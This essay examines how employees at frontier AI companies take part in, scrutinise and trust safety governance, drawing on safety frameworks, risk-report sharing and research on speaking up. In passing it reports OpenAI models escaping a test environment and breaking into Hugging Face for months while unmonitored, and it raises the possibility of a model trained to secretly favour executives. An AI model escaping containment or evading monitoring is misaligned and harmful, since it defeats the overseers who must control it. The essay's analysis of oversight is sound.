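# Employee participation and trust in organisational AI safety governance

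## Who makes AI safety decisions inside a company, and where employees come in

Employee participation in AI safety governance is the role staff play in their company's decisions about whether its AI is safe enough to train, use or release. The subject matters most at frontier AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. Each company's internal safety governance consists of the policies, officers, committees and procedures it has for making these decisions.

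A safety framework is a company's published set of rules on which AI risks it tests for and what it must do when a risk reaches a threshold. A risk report sets out the evidence and argument that a model's risks are acceptable. New rules in California and the European Union now cover some of these practices. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit those rules, though it kept its older framework as the foundation. Companies still largely decide for themselves whether to release a given model.

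Employees run most of the tests, draft the reports and build the safeguards, but a handful of executives make the safety decisions. Everyone else has to judge how far to rely on those decisions. Trust is an employee's willingness to rely on an arrangement, for instance by assuming that a committee read the test results carefully. An arrangement is trustworthy if it deserves that reliance. A persuasive staff meeting can increase employees' trust without making the arrangement more trustworthy.

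### One model's route through OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) set the rules for Astra, a model the company was developing in the summer of 2026. The framework covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

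Every model in scope first goes through automated tests. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for deeper study, such as attacks by human experts or a laboratory trial. If the model has crossed a threshold, a Safeguards Report describes how the harm could happen, how well each protection works and how much risk remains. Together, the two documents serve as a risk report. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or recommend stronger ones.

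OpenAI's safety review group can only recommend. The chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions, including how much remaining risk to accept, and may act without the group's participation. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster". The same leadership appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any decisions the group itself has to make.

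The board can overrule that person. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse decisions or order a different course. In September 2024 OpenAI said that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee, along with the full board, would have authority to delay a launch. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it, and Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, has since joined. Kolter described its powers as a little weaker than the company had. He told reporters that the panel could "request delays", according to Fortune (2025), and declined to say whether it had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential.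 Employees deciding whether to trust the committee therefore don't know whether it has ever stopped a release, unless they worked on one that it stopped.

This chain of decisions came under some strain in August 2026, when Astra did well enough in preliminary tests that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company tightened its security controls. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that it also paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI made a new monitoring system compulsory for its most capable training runs, which required roughly 20% more computing. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the model at the Critical level, the first OpenAI model to be placed there. Given the right tools, Astra could find unknown security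 flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened and tested the protections.

The 2025 framework has a rule for such a model that sounds stricter. It requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Whether delaying "parts" of the work satisfied this rule depends on when OpenAI considered the threshold reached and when it had its new standard ready. Staff are much better placed than outsiders to check either date. OpenAI may not keep the rule, since it announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework.

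### The same decision at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, the company's main assessment is a risk report, published every three to six months, on all its released models and the riskier ones it uses only internally. A newly released model that is significantly more capable than its predecessors gets a separate analysis. Anthropic's own subject experts carry out the main assessment and write the draft report. The company then asks for internal comments, particularly on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the draft and comments and decide whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to the models.

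Afterwards they send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. Ordinarily, then, both bodies learn of a decision after executives have made it. A board can always pressure a chief executive, but the policy requires the board and the Trust to approve a report only when the case for going ahead rests heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the dangers that other companies' models already create. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the choice of reviewers.

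The policy has no standing panel like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group between the experts and the two decision-makers, so there is no formal recommendation for them to reject. Dissent has to come through the comments, which are passed up with the report. A director can therefore read an engineer's criticism even after the chief executive has dismissed it. This is a strength of the design, and OpenAI's framework has no matching step.

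Google DeepMind's arrangements are harder to describe. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has familiar stages: early-warning tests, protective measures, an assessment of the remaining risk and, for models at the most dangerous levels, a safety case, which is a structured argument that the severe risks are down to an acceptable level. Release then waits until "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk, but the framework's one-paragraph section on governance does not identify that function. Google's update on AI responsibility (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases, and a council of senior Google managers and directors of Alphabet, its parent company, that complements the launch forums. The framework does not say who can overrule such a forum. One outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*,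 welcomed the updated framework as a whole but called the governance section thin. That criticism seems right, and the missing detail matters to staff because a Google employee who doubts a release cannot find out from the framework whom to persuade.

### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

Published frameworks can also be vague about who does the testing. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, set up a dedicated Preparedness team alongside the Safety Advisory Group, according to the summary in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents. The 2025 version does not name a team to run the tests.

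In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The timing drew attention because OpenAI models had recently escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson added that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Engadget apologised for its earlier story and said it now understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed the team. The correction at the top of The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) was more guarded. The Financial Times had not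 withdrawn its report, and nobody disputed that senior staff within existing teams were now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

The two sides agree on much of the new arrangement but disagree about whether it still amounts to a team. In its original article, which it left unchanged below the correction, The Next Web objected that no single team now had an overview of all the risks, and that a named team used to make the decision on critical thresholds. The second objection looks overstated, because under the 2025 framework the Safety Advisory Group makes that decision and the chief executive decides how to respond, and neither outlet reported any change there. The first is more serious, because some dangers span several subject areas. In an example from OpenAI's own framework, a model that is good at hacking and can also act alone for long stretches might get past the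 monitoring that the company needs to track every other risk.

There is a reasonable case for spreading the work out. The Next Web also pointed out that warnings sent to a central team can be filed and forgotten, while specialists who sit with the engineers see problems sooner. OpenAI slowed Astra down after the reorganisation, which is some evidence that the process still worked, although the company had not said who made that decision.

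The turnover may have mattered more to ordinary staff than the organisation chart. The recent departures listed in Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* included the head of safety systems, the head of ethics, the chief futurist and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams. An employee who had learned by June which manager would take a doubt about a test seriously might well have had to find another in August.

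### Four roles for an employee

Staff can enter these decision chains in four different roles, and a company may support one of them well and neglect the rest.

Employees can take part as informed readers, who see the evidence behind a decision. Anthropic has committed to sharing unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, and OpenAI's staff can ask for a summary of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. Reading the evidence doesn't change a decision by itself, but it is hard for employees to contribute in other ways without it.

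Employees who contribute evidence give decision-makers information they lack, such as a test result, a flaw in a method, or a sign that a safeguard fails in daily use. Anthropic holds a round of internal comments for this purpose. Employees can contribute evidence without having an opinion on whether the model should be released.

An employee who objects may accept every number in the company's risk report and still think the remaining risk is too high. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's framework entitles that employee to a reply.

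A reporter of breaches is someone who believes the company has broken the law or its own rules. Both companies have a speak-up channel, a formal internal route for raising such concerns by name or anonymously, and both promise to investigate. Whistleblowing is a broader term that covers reports of wrongdoing or danger by anyone with inside knowledge, whether made inside the organisation or to outsiders. The risk in every case is retaliation, meaning harm done to an employee for raising a concern, from being excluded from work to being dismissed.

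Objecting to a safety rule is easily confused with reporting a breach of one. In the Astra case, an engineer who thinks OpenAI failed to halt development when its framework required it is alleging a breach, which an investigator can settle with dates and documents. A colleague who thinks the framework itself is too lax is making an objection. If that objection goes to a channel built for breaches, the investigator will find that nobody broke a rule and close the file without addressing whether the framework is too lax.

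Contributing, objecting and reporting are all forms of employee voice: raising ideas, doubts or objections with people who can act on them. Informed scrutiny is more demanding because it means checking a safety decision with access to its evidence, enough expertise and time, and a way to get an answer. Adding 200 people to a distribution list, for example, gives them access but not the time to examine the evidence. Employees also won't speak up or scrutinise decisions if they expect to suffer for it, so research on the subject often refers to psychological safety and safety culture. Psychological safety is a shared belief in a group that speaking up will not bring punishment or humiliation. Safety culture is the set of shared habits and expectations that determine how people treat risk in daily work.

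### What insiders can see, and what they miss

The strongest reason to involve employees is that they see things outsiders cannot. Companies use models internally before the public can examine them, and they redact parts of what they later publish. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review if a report covers a model that could largely automate AI research and the redactions hide something a reasonable outside researcher would need. Executives, the board or the Trust decide whether the redactions hide such information. But according to the policy, the many employees who have read the full text can raise concerns if they think the public version hides too much.

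The Hugging Face break-in shows the value and limits of inside knowledge. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model that escaped because, as chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained in Constantin's account, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Some people at OpenAI could have known about that gap in advance, while outsiders had no way to know. But staff also can't see what a model is doing when it isn't monitored, and The Next Web reported that the breakout went on for months before anyone caught it.

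Most employees see only part of what their company does. Anthropic shares the fully unredacted report with only a limited group, OpenAI withholds highly sensitive material from its summaries, and a person who builds one safeguard may know little about the others.

Employees may also have a financial reason not to object to a release. Staff at these companies commonly hold shares or options, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, so employees who asked for a delay could lose money if they got it. Anthropic does not let an outside evaluator (an independent body with access to test a company's models or examine its safety practices) review a risk report if the evaluator, or anyone conducting the review, has a financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers also may not have close personal relationships with people there, which the policy defines as family ties,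 romance or a shared home. An employee with shares would fail the financial test, and many who passed the personal test would still find it hard to be impartial about a report their colleagues wrote. Employees' views are still useful, since nobody expects them to act as auditors, but staff approval is weak evidence that a model is safe. An objection from someone who stands to lose money by it deserves closer attention.

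Employees also disagree about AI risk itself, and more access will not necessarily lead them to agree. Anthropic justifies its present policy by arguing that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. A researcher who accepts this argument may approve a report that a colleague rejects, even though both have read the same test results and neither has found a mistake. A count of objectors is therefore not very informative unless it separates those who dispute the evidence from those who dispute the argument for the policy.

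## Why employees speak up or stay silent, and what earns their trust

Anthropic asks staff to comment on its draft risk reports, and both Anthropic and OpenAI run speak-up channels. These measures only help if employees use them. Researchers have spent decades studying why people speak up or stay silent, mostly in factories, hospitals and offices, and have found that fear of punishment is only part of the explanation. People also keep quiet because speaking up seems out of place, or because they expect it to change nothing.

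### What keeps people quiet

Amy Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, recalls two nurses in the same hospital. One told her that because the drugs were so toxic, nurses were never afraid to tell the nurse manager about a mistake. The other said that people who made mistakes got "put on trial". Edmondson then studied an office-furniture maker with about 5,000 employees to test whether such expectations matter. There, 427 members of 51 teams responded to statements such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team", and managers outside each team who received its work rated the team separately.

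Teams that scored high on psychological safety also did more of what Edmondson calls learning behaviour, such as asking for feedback, discussing errors and trying things out. The correlation was .80 when team members rated their own learning behaviour and .60 when the outside managers rated it (1 would be a perfect correlation). The .60 is the better guide, because the .80 comes from the same people rating both safety and learning on the same questionnaire, and a cheerful team may rate everything higher. Neither correlation shows whether safety produces learning or teams that learn well come to feel safe.

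Edmondson found that teammates tended to agree about how psychologically safe their team was, while teams within the same company differed a good deal. An AI company could therefore have one research group whose members argue freely and another where nobody questions the lead, and a company-wide average would hide the difference. Edmondson also distinguishes psychological safety from closeness, since members of a close-knit group may be less willing to challenge each other.

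Some reluctance comes from habits that people bring with them. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, studied taken-for-granted beliefs about when speaking up at work is risky or inappropriate. They began with interviews at a large corporation, where employees held back even suggestions meant to help the company, and went on to surveys that tested how widely people held the beliefs. They identified five:

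- The boss feels attached to the present way of doing things and will take criticism personally.
- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
- You should not go over the boss's head.
- You should not embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up damages your career.

The belief that employees need solid data before speaking up is a particular problem in AI safety, where the first sign of a dangerous ability may be one odd test result that nobody can yet reproduce. People who hold such beliefs may stay silent without feeling afraid, so a new policy against retaliation may not persuade someone who has never consciously weighed the risk to speak up. According to *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work* (Glassenberg, 2012), people absorb these beliefs from dealings with authority over time, so a company's recruits may bring beliefs they formed under previous bosses.

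How much employees speak up is only weakly related to how much they hold back. Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021), in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, pooled earlier studies and found a correlation of only −.15 between the two. An engineer can comment on test methods every week and still never mention that her manager is rushing the tests. Psychological safety was more closely tied to how much people held back, while perceived impact, the belief that speaking up will make a difference, was more closely tied to how much they said. The researchers found the same pattern when they followed a panel of workers for six months.

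In 1999, Edmondson similarly proposed that people reveal errors when they both expect no rejection and think the team can use the information. Her data gave mixed support for the second condition. Once she accounted for psychological safety, confidence in the team's abilities did not predict members' ratings of their own learning, though it did help predict outside managers' ratings. Sherf and colleagues' larger body of evidence more strongly supports the view that removing fear and giving people a reason to speak are separate tasks.

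Staying silent may also contribute to burnout. Sherf and colleagues found that burnout was more strongly linked to silence than to speaking up, though exhaustion may also cause people to stay silent.

### Weighing a report

Suppose an engineer discovers, a week before a model's release, that one of its safeguards fails in very long conversations. Let *p* be the chance that her report gets the flaw fixed and *B* what the fix is worth to her. Let *q* be the chance of retaliation, *C* its cost to her, and *k* the time and awkwardness of reporting. On a simple calculation she reports if

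*pB* > *qC* + *k*.

In an example with invented numbers, she would give up 60 days' pay to see the flaw fixed. Retaliation would cost her 240 days' pay, roughly a working year, and the effort of reporting is equivalent to two days' pay whatever happens. Whether she reports the flaw depends on the reporting channel.

| Channel | Chance of a fix | Chance of retaliation | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Balance |
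|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, with little effect | 10% | 5% | 6 | 14 | −8 |
| Safe but useless | 2% | 0% | 1.2 | 2 | −0.8 |
| Risky but effective | 40% | 5% | 24 | 14 | +10 |
| Safe and effective | 40% | 0% | 24 | 2 | +22 |

Protection can be enough to change her mind. If the company removed the 5% risk of retaliation from the channel in the top row, her balance would rise from −8 to +4 and she would report. But she would not use the safe, ineffective channel, even though it carries no risk of retaliation, because a 2% chance of a fix is not worth two days' trouble. She would do better to use the channel that is risky but effective.

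A reporting channel that nobody uses tends to stay unused. Employees see no successful reports, so their estimate of *p* stays low, and executives may take the silence as good news. The channel will still receive a few grave warnings. An engineer who thought a flaw could kill people might value a fix at 1,000 days' pay, and then even a 2% chance of getting one would justify the effort. But the company won't hear about small anomalies that might have been cheap to fix early.

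Who receives the report also affects *p*. *Agency to Implement Voice* (Burris et al., 2022) argues that a basic reason people speak up is to get something corrected, and presents evidence that the recipient's rank and competence affect whether speaking up benefits employees' own performance. A human resources officer with no say over releases, however helpful, is a poor choice to receive reports of flaws in safeguards.

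The engineer has to guess at all these numbers. Secrecy makes *p* hard to estimate. OpenAI's staff, for example, can't look up how often the board's safety committee has delayed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Offering anonymity lowers *q* only if staff believe in it. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, lists a February 2026 report that OpenAI's security team had used a custom version of ChatGPT, with access to internal messages, to narrow down who could have leaked information to the press. That case concerned leaks, but it could make an employee doubt that an internal report would stay anonymous. And if five colleagues know about the flaw, each may leave the reporting to the others.

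The formula describes someone who weighs whether to speak. The beliefs that Detert and Edmondson studied can keep people silent before they weigh anything. Others speak because they think it is right, with little regard for the odds.

### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) concludes that at least 87% of the whistleblowers it examined acted partly for moral reasons. To help governments design a reporting office for AI, Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries, most commonly intelligence and energy. Beri and Baker spent roughly 90 to 180 minutes on each case, reading interviews and press coverage.

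Between 43% and 83% of the 30 people in the sample had feared retaliation. The range is wide because the sources were clear about only 18 of them, of whom 13 had feared it and five had not. The lower figure assumes that none of the 12 unclear cases had feared retaliation, and the higher figure assumes that all of them had. Calculated the same way, between 40% and 83% had doubted that anyone would act on what they reported. These two concerns, which both enter the engineer's calculation, were about equally common in this sample.

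Many of the fears came true. Of the 30 whistleblowers, between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, most often harassment or unjust dismissal, and 43% to 57% had their careers harmed. For 17% to 30%, though, whistleblowing helped their careers. Only four (13%) sought anonymity, and all four got it, but two later lost it.

These percentages don't belong in the engineer's calculation. Everyone in the sample reported and, as Beri and Baker acknowledge, did so successfully. Without a comparable group who kept quiet, these cases can't show whether fear or doubt stops people. They also don't show how likely an ordinary employee is to face retaliation. A dismissal or a death threat makes a case more newsworthy, which probably raises the share of cases with retaliation, while people whose employers silenced them early never reached the lists.

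Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83% made their last report to an outsider. This fits the idea that people go outside when internal channels fail. It may also reflect how people came to be on the lists, because someone whose internal report quietly solved a problem was unlikely to become famous enough to be included.

The way the sample was selected distorts the figure for anonymity most, since named whistleblowers are more likely to become well known. Beri and Baker doubt that the 13% holds for whistleblowers in general. Even if the sample were unbiased, it is small enough that the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 30%. AIWI's list of insiders from AI and large technology companies shows almost the reverse pattern, with six named and 16 anonymous, because its compilers also looked for people who had spoken to journalists anonymously.

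### What makes a safety committee worth trusting

An employee who takes a problem to a committee relies on its members to deal with it without harming her career. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another person's actions, whether or not you can monitor or control that person. In this model, trust depends on how you perceive the other person's ability, benevolence and integrity. It also depends on your own propensity to trust, a fairly stable trait that leads some people to trust almost anyone and others almost no one.

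Ability means the skills and other qualities that give someone influence in a particular domain. It doesn't carry over to other domains, so executives with excellent judgment about product launches may be poor at spotting a badly designed biology test. Ability also requires influence as well as knowledge. Even if OpenAI filled its Safety Advisory Group with the world's best specialists, an employee might still hesitate to rely on it because the chief executive can reject its recommendations.

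Benevolence is a trusted person's wish to do good to the one who trusts them, apart from any selfish motive. For the engineer, it means that committee members would support her even if her report embarrassed someone senior. Mayer and colleagues illustrate benevolence with a mentor and a protégé, where the protégé is both the one who trusts and the one who stands to lose. But a safety committee's mistakes could mostly harm people outside the company. Its members might treat staff kindly while giving the public little thought, so an employee has reason to ask whether they care about both.

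In this model, integrity means holding to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. A committee that applies its framework consistently will still fail this test for an employee who thinks the framework is too lax. People also consider whether actions match words. When OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework while Astra was testing the limits of the old one, staff had reason to examine the change closely, whatever the merits of the new rules.

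A lack of any one of these can undermine trust. The model also assumes that the trusted party is identifiable and acts by choice. Google's framework refers only to "the appropriate governance function", so an employee relying on it would not know which committee's integrity to judge.

Mayer and colleagues expect integrity to matter most early on, when a newcomer has only reputation and past record to go by. Evidence of benevolence comes later, from personal dealings. This helps explain why the turnover at OpenAI mattered to staff, because even an able and honest successor has no history of personal dealings with them.

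Later research broadly supports the model. Colquitt, Scott and LePine's *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity* (2007) combined 132 samples and, after correcting for measurement error, found that trust correlated .67 with perceived ability, .63 with benevolence and .62 with integrity. The three perceptions correlated about as strongly with one another, so employees may not separate them as neatly as the theory does. Many of the studies measured trust and these perceptions at the same time, so it is unclear whether seeing leaders as honest makes people trust them or the reverse.

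Integrity was linked much more strongly to trust in leaders (.67) than to trust in coworkers (.13). The size of the gap is uncertain because the coworker figure comes from only four samples, whose results varied widely. Still, keeping promises plausibly matters more in people who have power over employees, such as members of safety committees.

### Fair procedure, and who does the listening

People care about how authorities make decisions as well as what they decide. Edmondson cites work by Tyler and Lind, who found that people pay close attention to the tone and quality of their treatment and comply more willingly when they feel valued. By treating employees well, a company can earn their trust in a committee, but it can also get them to comply with a committee that does not deserve trust.

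*The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management* (Mayer and Davis, 1999) tested whether a procedure can change trust by surveying production workers and supervisors at a small plastics manufacturer in the American Midwest three times over 14 months. Employees complained that the old appraisals didn't reflect their work. Management bought a new system in which employees also appraised themselves, and supervisors had to meet with them to reconcile the two appraisals before submitting a rating. Reviews took place on hiring anniversaries, so by the last survey, more or less by chance, some employees had gone through the new process and others had not yet done so.

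Among the 79 people who gave usable answers both before and after the new appraisal was introduced, trust in top management rose from 2.87 to 3.24 on a five-point scale for those who had gone through it, but only from 2.94 to 2.97 for those who had not. The employees had played no part in choosing the system, so people can apparently come to trust a fairer procedure that others designed for them. The sample is small. The new reviews also decided pay rises, so money may explain some of the increase in trust.

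A safety committee could borrow the reconciliation step by asking an objector to confirm that its summary of her evidence is right before it decides, and then explaining its decision to her. However, Mayer and Davis measured whether employees thought the appraisals were accurate, with no independent check on whether they were, so a committee that listened courteously and wrote thoughtful replies but never changed a decision might gain trust in much the same way, at least for a while.

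*AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance* (Tamme and Levin, 2026) is about the difference between feeling listened to and changing something. Tamme and Levin suggest that when a manager listens, the company learns something and the employee feels respected, and that an AI listener might help the company learn more but leave the employee feeling less respected. They plan to randomly assign about 2,000 consultants at a global strategy firm to one of three conditions: no organised way to speak up, a survey backed by a human coach, or a weekly conversation with an AI agent. They would then track suggestions, well-being and performance ratings for three to six months.

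This is a research proposal that reports no results from the experiment, real or simulated, so it can't show whether AI listening works. Tamme and Levin intend to measure well-being through the firm's regular team survey, but they don't explain how they would get those answers from consultants who have no organised way to speak up. Higher performance ratings are also a questionable sign of success for safety purposes, since an employee whose objection delays a release may get a worse rating for it even if the objection greatly helps the company.

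The proposal reports that 60% of those asked to take the firm's existing survey in 2025 responded, and that only about 19% of surveys in one month's sample contained any written comment. Asking people every week evidently doesn't lead most of them to put a concern into words.

### When low trust is justified and high trust is a warning

Low trust is justified when an employee can point to what is missing, for example if nobody on the committee understands the test in dispute or earlier reports went unanswered. Mayer and colleagues describe a boss who always "shoots the messenger". His reaction is predictable, and subordinates who keep bad news from him have judged him correctly. If a company overcomes this sort of distrust with a persuasive presentation, it makes its position worse, because staff will then rely on something that still doesn't work.

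Some distrust has more to do with the employee than with the committee. One person may be slow to trust any committee, and another may have learned to keep quiet under a bad manager somewhere else. One sceptic is therefore weak evidence of a problem with the committee. Distrust deserves far more attention when it is concentrated among people who have taken problems to the committee, especially if colleagues who have never dealt with it are content.

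Colquitt and colleagues note that people who trust their leaders and coworkers can concentrate on their work instead of putting energy into monitoring them. This helps in most jobs, but high trust can be a problem when the work includes checking whether a risk report is right. For example, 200 people might receive the report and each assume that somebody else has read the appendix.

A company should worry most about high trust when that trust barely responds to events. If the company loosens a safety rule or loses its most respected safety manager and employees' trust doesn't change, they may not be paying attention. The same may be true if employees report great confidence in a committee but can't name a decision that an employee's objection changed. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a run of good decisions that gave nobody a reason to object. The way to find out is to ask for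 the reasoning behind a few of those decisions.

Informed scrutiny probably works best where employees feel very safe in their own team and trust the committee only as much as its record justifies. Employees whose concerns the committee rejected are the best people to ask about that record. If they got a proper answer and would bring the next problem to the same committee, that is better evidence for trusting it than the confidence of colleagues who have never used it.

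## What employees are told about risks and safety decisions

Employees can't check the reasoning behind a safety decision until they see that reasoning. How much of it they see depends partly on their security clearance and partly on whether they know there is a decision to ask about.

### How a risk report reaches staff

Anthropic employees may read a risk report as a draft, if the company asks for their criticism, or in final form, after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. Under its July 2026 policy, Anthropic gives the unredacted final report to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version to everyone with regular security clearance. The public gets a separate redacted version. All full-time employees also receive the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out the company's goals for improving its protections.

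The sharing rule covers only final reports, so employees who weren't consulted may not learn of a decision until executives have made it. The policy doesn't specify whom the company must consult. In February 2026 Anthropic still required comments from "separate internal reviewers". The July version requires only "comprehensive internal feedback", which the drafters' own teammates could supply.

Employees' comments go to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but Anthropic doesn't promise to answer them or show them to other staff, so an engineer who doubts a test may never learn that colleagues raised the same doubt.

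Anthropic has been more open than this in the past. In 2025 it published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, together with a critical review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team. The main authors wrote on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog that they largely agreed with the internal review and an outside one but did not endorse every concern. They published without waiting for consensus, so any employee could read the objections and judge the reply. The current policy doesn't require Anthropic to do this again.

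OpenAI's arrangement is weaker. Staff can ask for a summary, but they have to know about a decision before they can ask. A Google employee can't even tell from the company's framework which body to ask.

### How Anthropic's rule has changed

| Policy version | What staff with regular clearance get | What a smaller group gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | No promise to share results with staff | Results go to the board and the Trust |
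| 2.2, May 2025 | Summaries without highly sensitive material | Minimally redacted reports, for "a subset of staff" |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Unredacted risk reports | Nothing extra |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Minimally redacted risk reports | Unredacted risk reports, for at least 200 employees |

The rows are not perfectly comparable because the documents changed too. In 2025 Anthropic wrote separate reports on a model's capabilities and its safeguards, while a risk report covers many models at once. Even so, ordinary staff gained a great deal of access in February 2026, lost some of it less than five months later, and still get more than they did in 2025.

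Anthropic said in July that some information might be both "material to our risk assessment" and so sensitive that fewer employees should have it, especially as the company grew. The passages withheld from ordinary staff could therefore affect the assessment's conclusion, in which case those staff can't fully check it.

The same update committed Anthropic to disclosing every redaction in the public version, but not in the version that regular-clearance staff receive, so those staff may not know that a passage is missing. Readers of Anthropic's public report of February 2026 could at least see from the contents page that the company had redacted an entire appendix. The minimum of 200 readers is also fixed, so it represents a shrinking share of a growing workforce.

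### Models that only staff can see

Staff are most valuable as witnesses when a company uses a model it has not released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes one that Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report. Employees use Model 2 heavily for coding and agentic work. It scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 (thezvi, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). Customers and academics can't try Model 2, so if it has a fault that appears only in daily use, Anthropic's staff will probably be the first to see it.

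Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than any model it has already analysed publicly. The requirement covers risks from misalignment, where a model acts against its developers' intentions, and from the automation of research. Only insiders are in a position to notice if the company is slow to make the determination that starts the 30 days. The company need not disclose anything about models below the risk threshold.

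Companies have differed widely in how they treat internal use. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, surveyed several developers. One said that outside safety tests finished only after broad internal deployment, and another said it had no formal risk management requirements for internal deployment. OpenAI pointed to its framework's rules for models at the Critical level and said it had no such models. That answer is now out of date because of Astra.

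Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a list of questions for companies to answer. They define an internally deployed model as one that carries out "privileged tasks", which materially shape the developer's research, development or infrastructure, such as writing training code or testing other models. A publicly sold model therefore counts if the company also uses it for such tasks.

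Their questions cover a model's capabilities, its uses, its safety protections and its governance. They would start with these four:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and how would it respond to them?
- How do the model's abilities differ from those of public models?
- What protections are in place?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

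Companies would report after any significant change in how they use these models, and at least every 90 days. The public would get a high-level account, while regulators and trusted evaluators would get the sensitive details. California's SB 53 already requires quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, and New York's RAISE Act will require similar ones. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the California law doesn't specify what companies should disclose about internal deployments.

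The proposal acknowledges that outsiders will struggle to verify the answers companies give regulators without access to the models and the systems around them. Many employees have that access, but the proposal doesn't provide for giving them the reports. A company could easily show staff the answers it sends to a regulator, with cuts where necessary. If it reported that a human expert reviews 80% of changes, an engineer who works on training would know whether that was true.

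### Catching errors and checking leaders

Wider reading might catch failures like several of those in Anthropic's August report, because the relevant facts were spread across the company. According to thezvi, Anthropic discovered that it had again trained models on transcripts of AI deception that it meant to exclude. It had misconfigured the filters for several generations of models without anyone noticing, and its teams had failed to communicate about what the filters should do. Someone who knew how the filters actually worked might have spotted the problem by reading a clear description of how they were supposed to work.

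Another case shows that access to risk reports alone is not enough. Anthropic uses automated filters, called classifiers, to block requests for help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that from May 2025 to April 2026 the filters did not run on traffic through the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms. The filters were still off when Anthropic published its February risk report, which all regular-clearance staff were entitled to read in full under the policy then in force.

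Another argument for wide disclosure is political. Charnock and colleagues note the concern that internal models could concentrate power within AI companies, or that insiders could misuse them without outside oversight. A few executives who wanted to train a model that secretly favoured their own interests would once have needed many engineers, any of whom could have refused or told someone. As models do more of the engineering, the executives need fewer people, so fewer find out through their work. Rules on internal disclosure could make up for some of that lost knowledge.

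Anthropic recommends that, once models can automate AI research, every company in the industry should have controls that stop even its chief executive from getting around the rules on internal use. Its own plans include keeping logs of all critical development work and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. The results have to reach somebody who does not answer to the person under suspicion. If only executives see them, the system will be much better at catching junior staff than executives.

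Informed employees are only a partial check on a small group of leaders. They may share their leaders' aims, and leaders who choose which 200 people read the full report could choose loyal ones. Still, a secret plan is harder to carry out if many people with different jobs and managers expect a full report every few months and would notice if it stopped coming.

### What can go wrong when more people know

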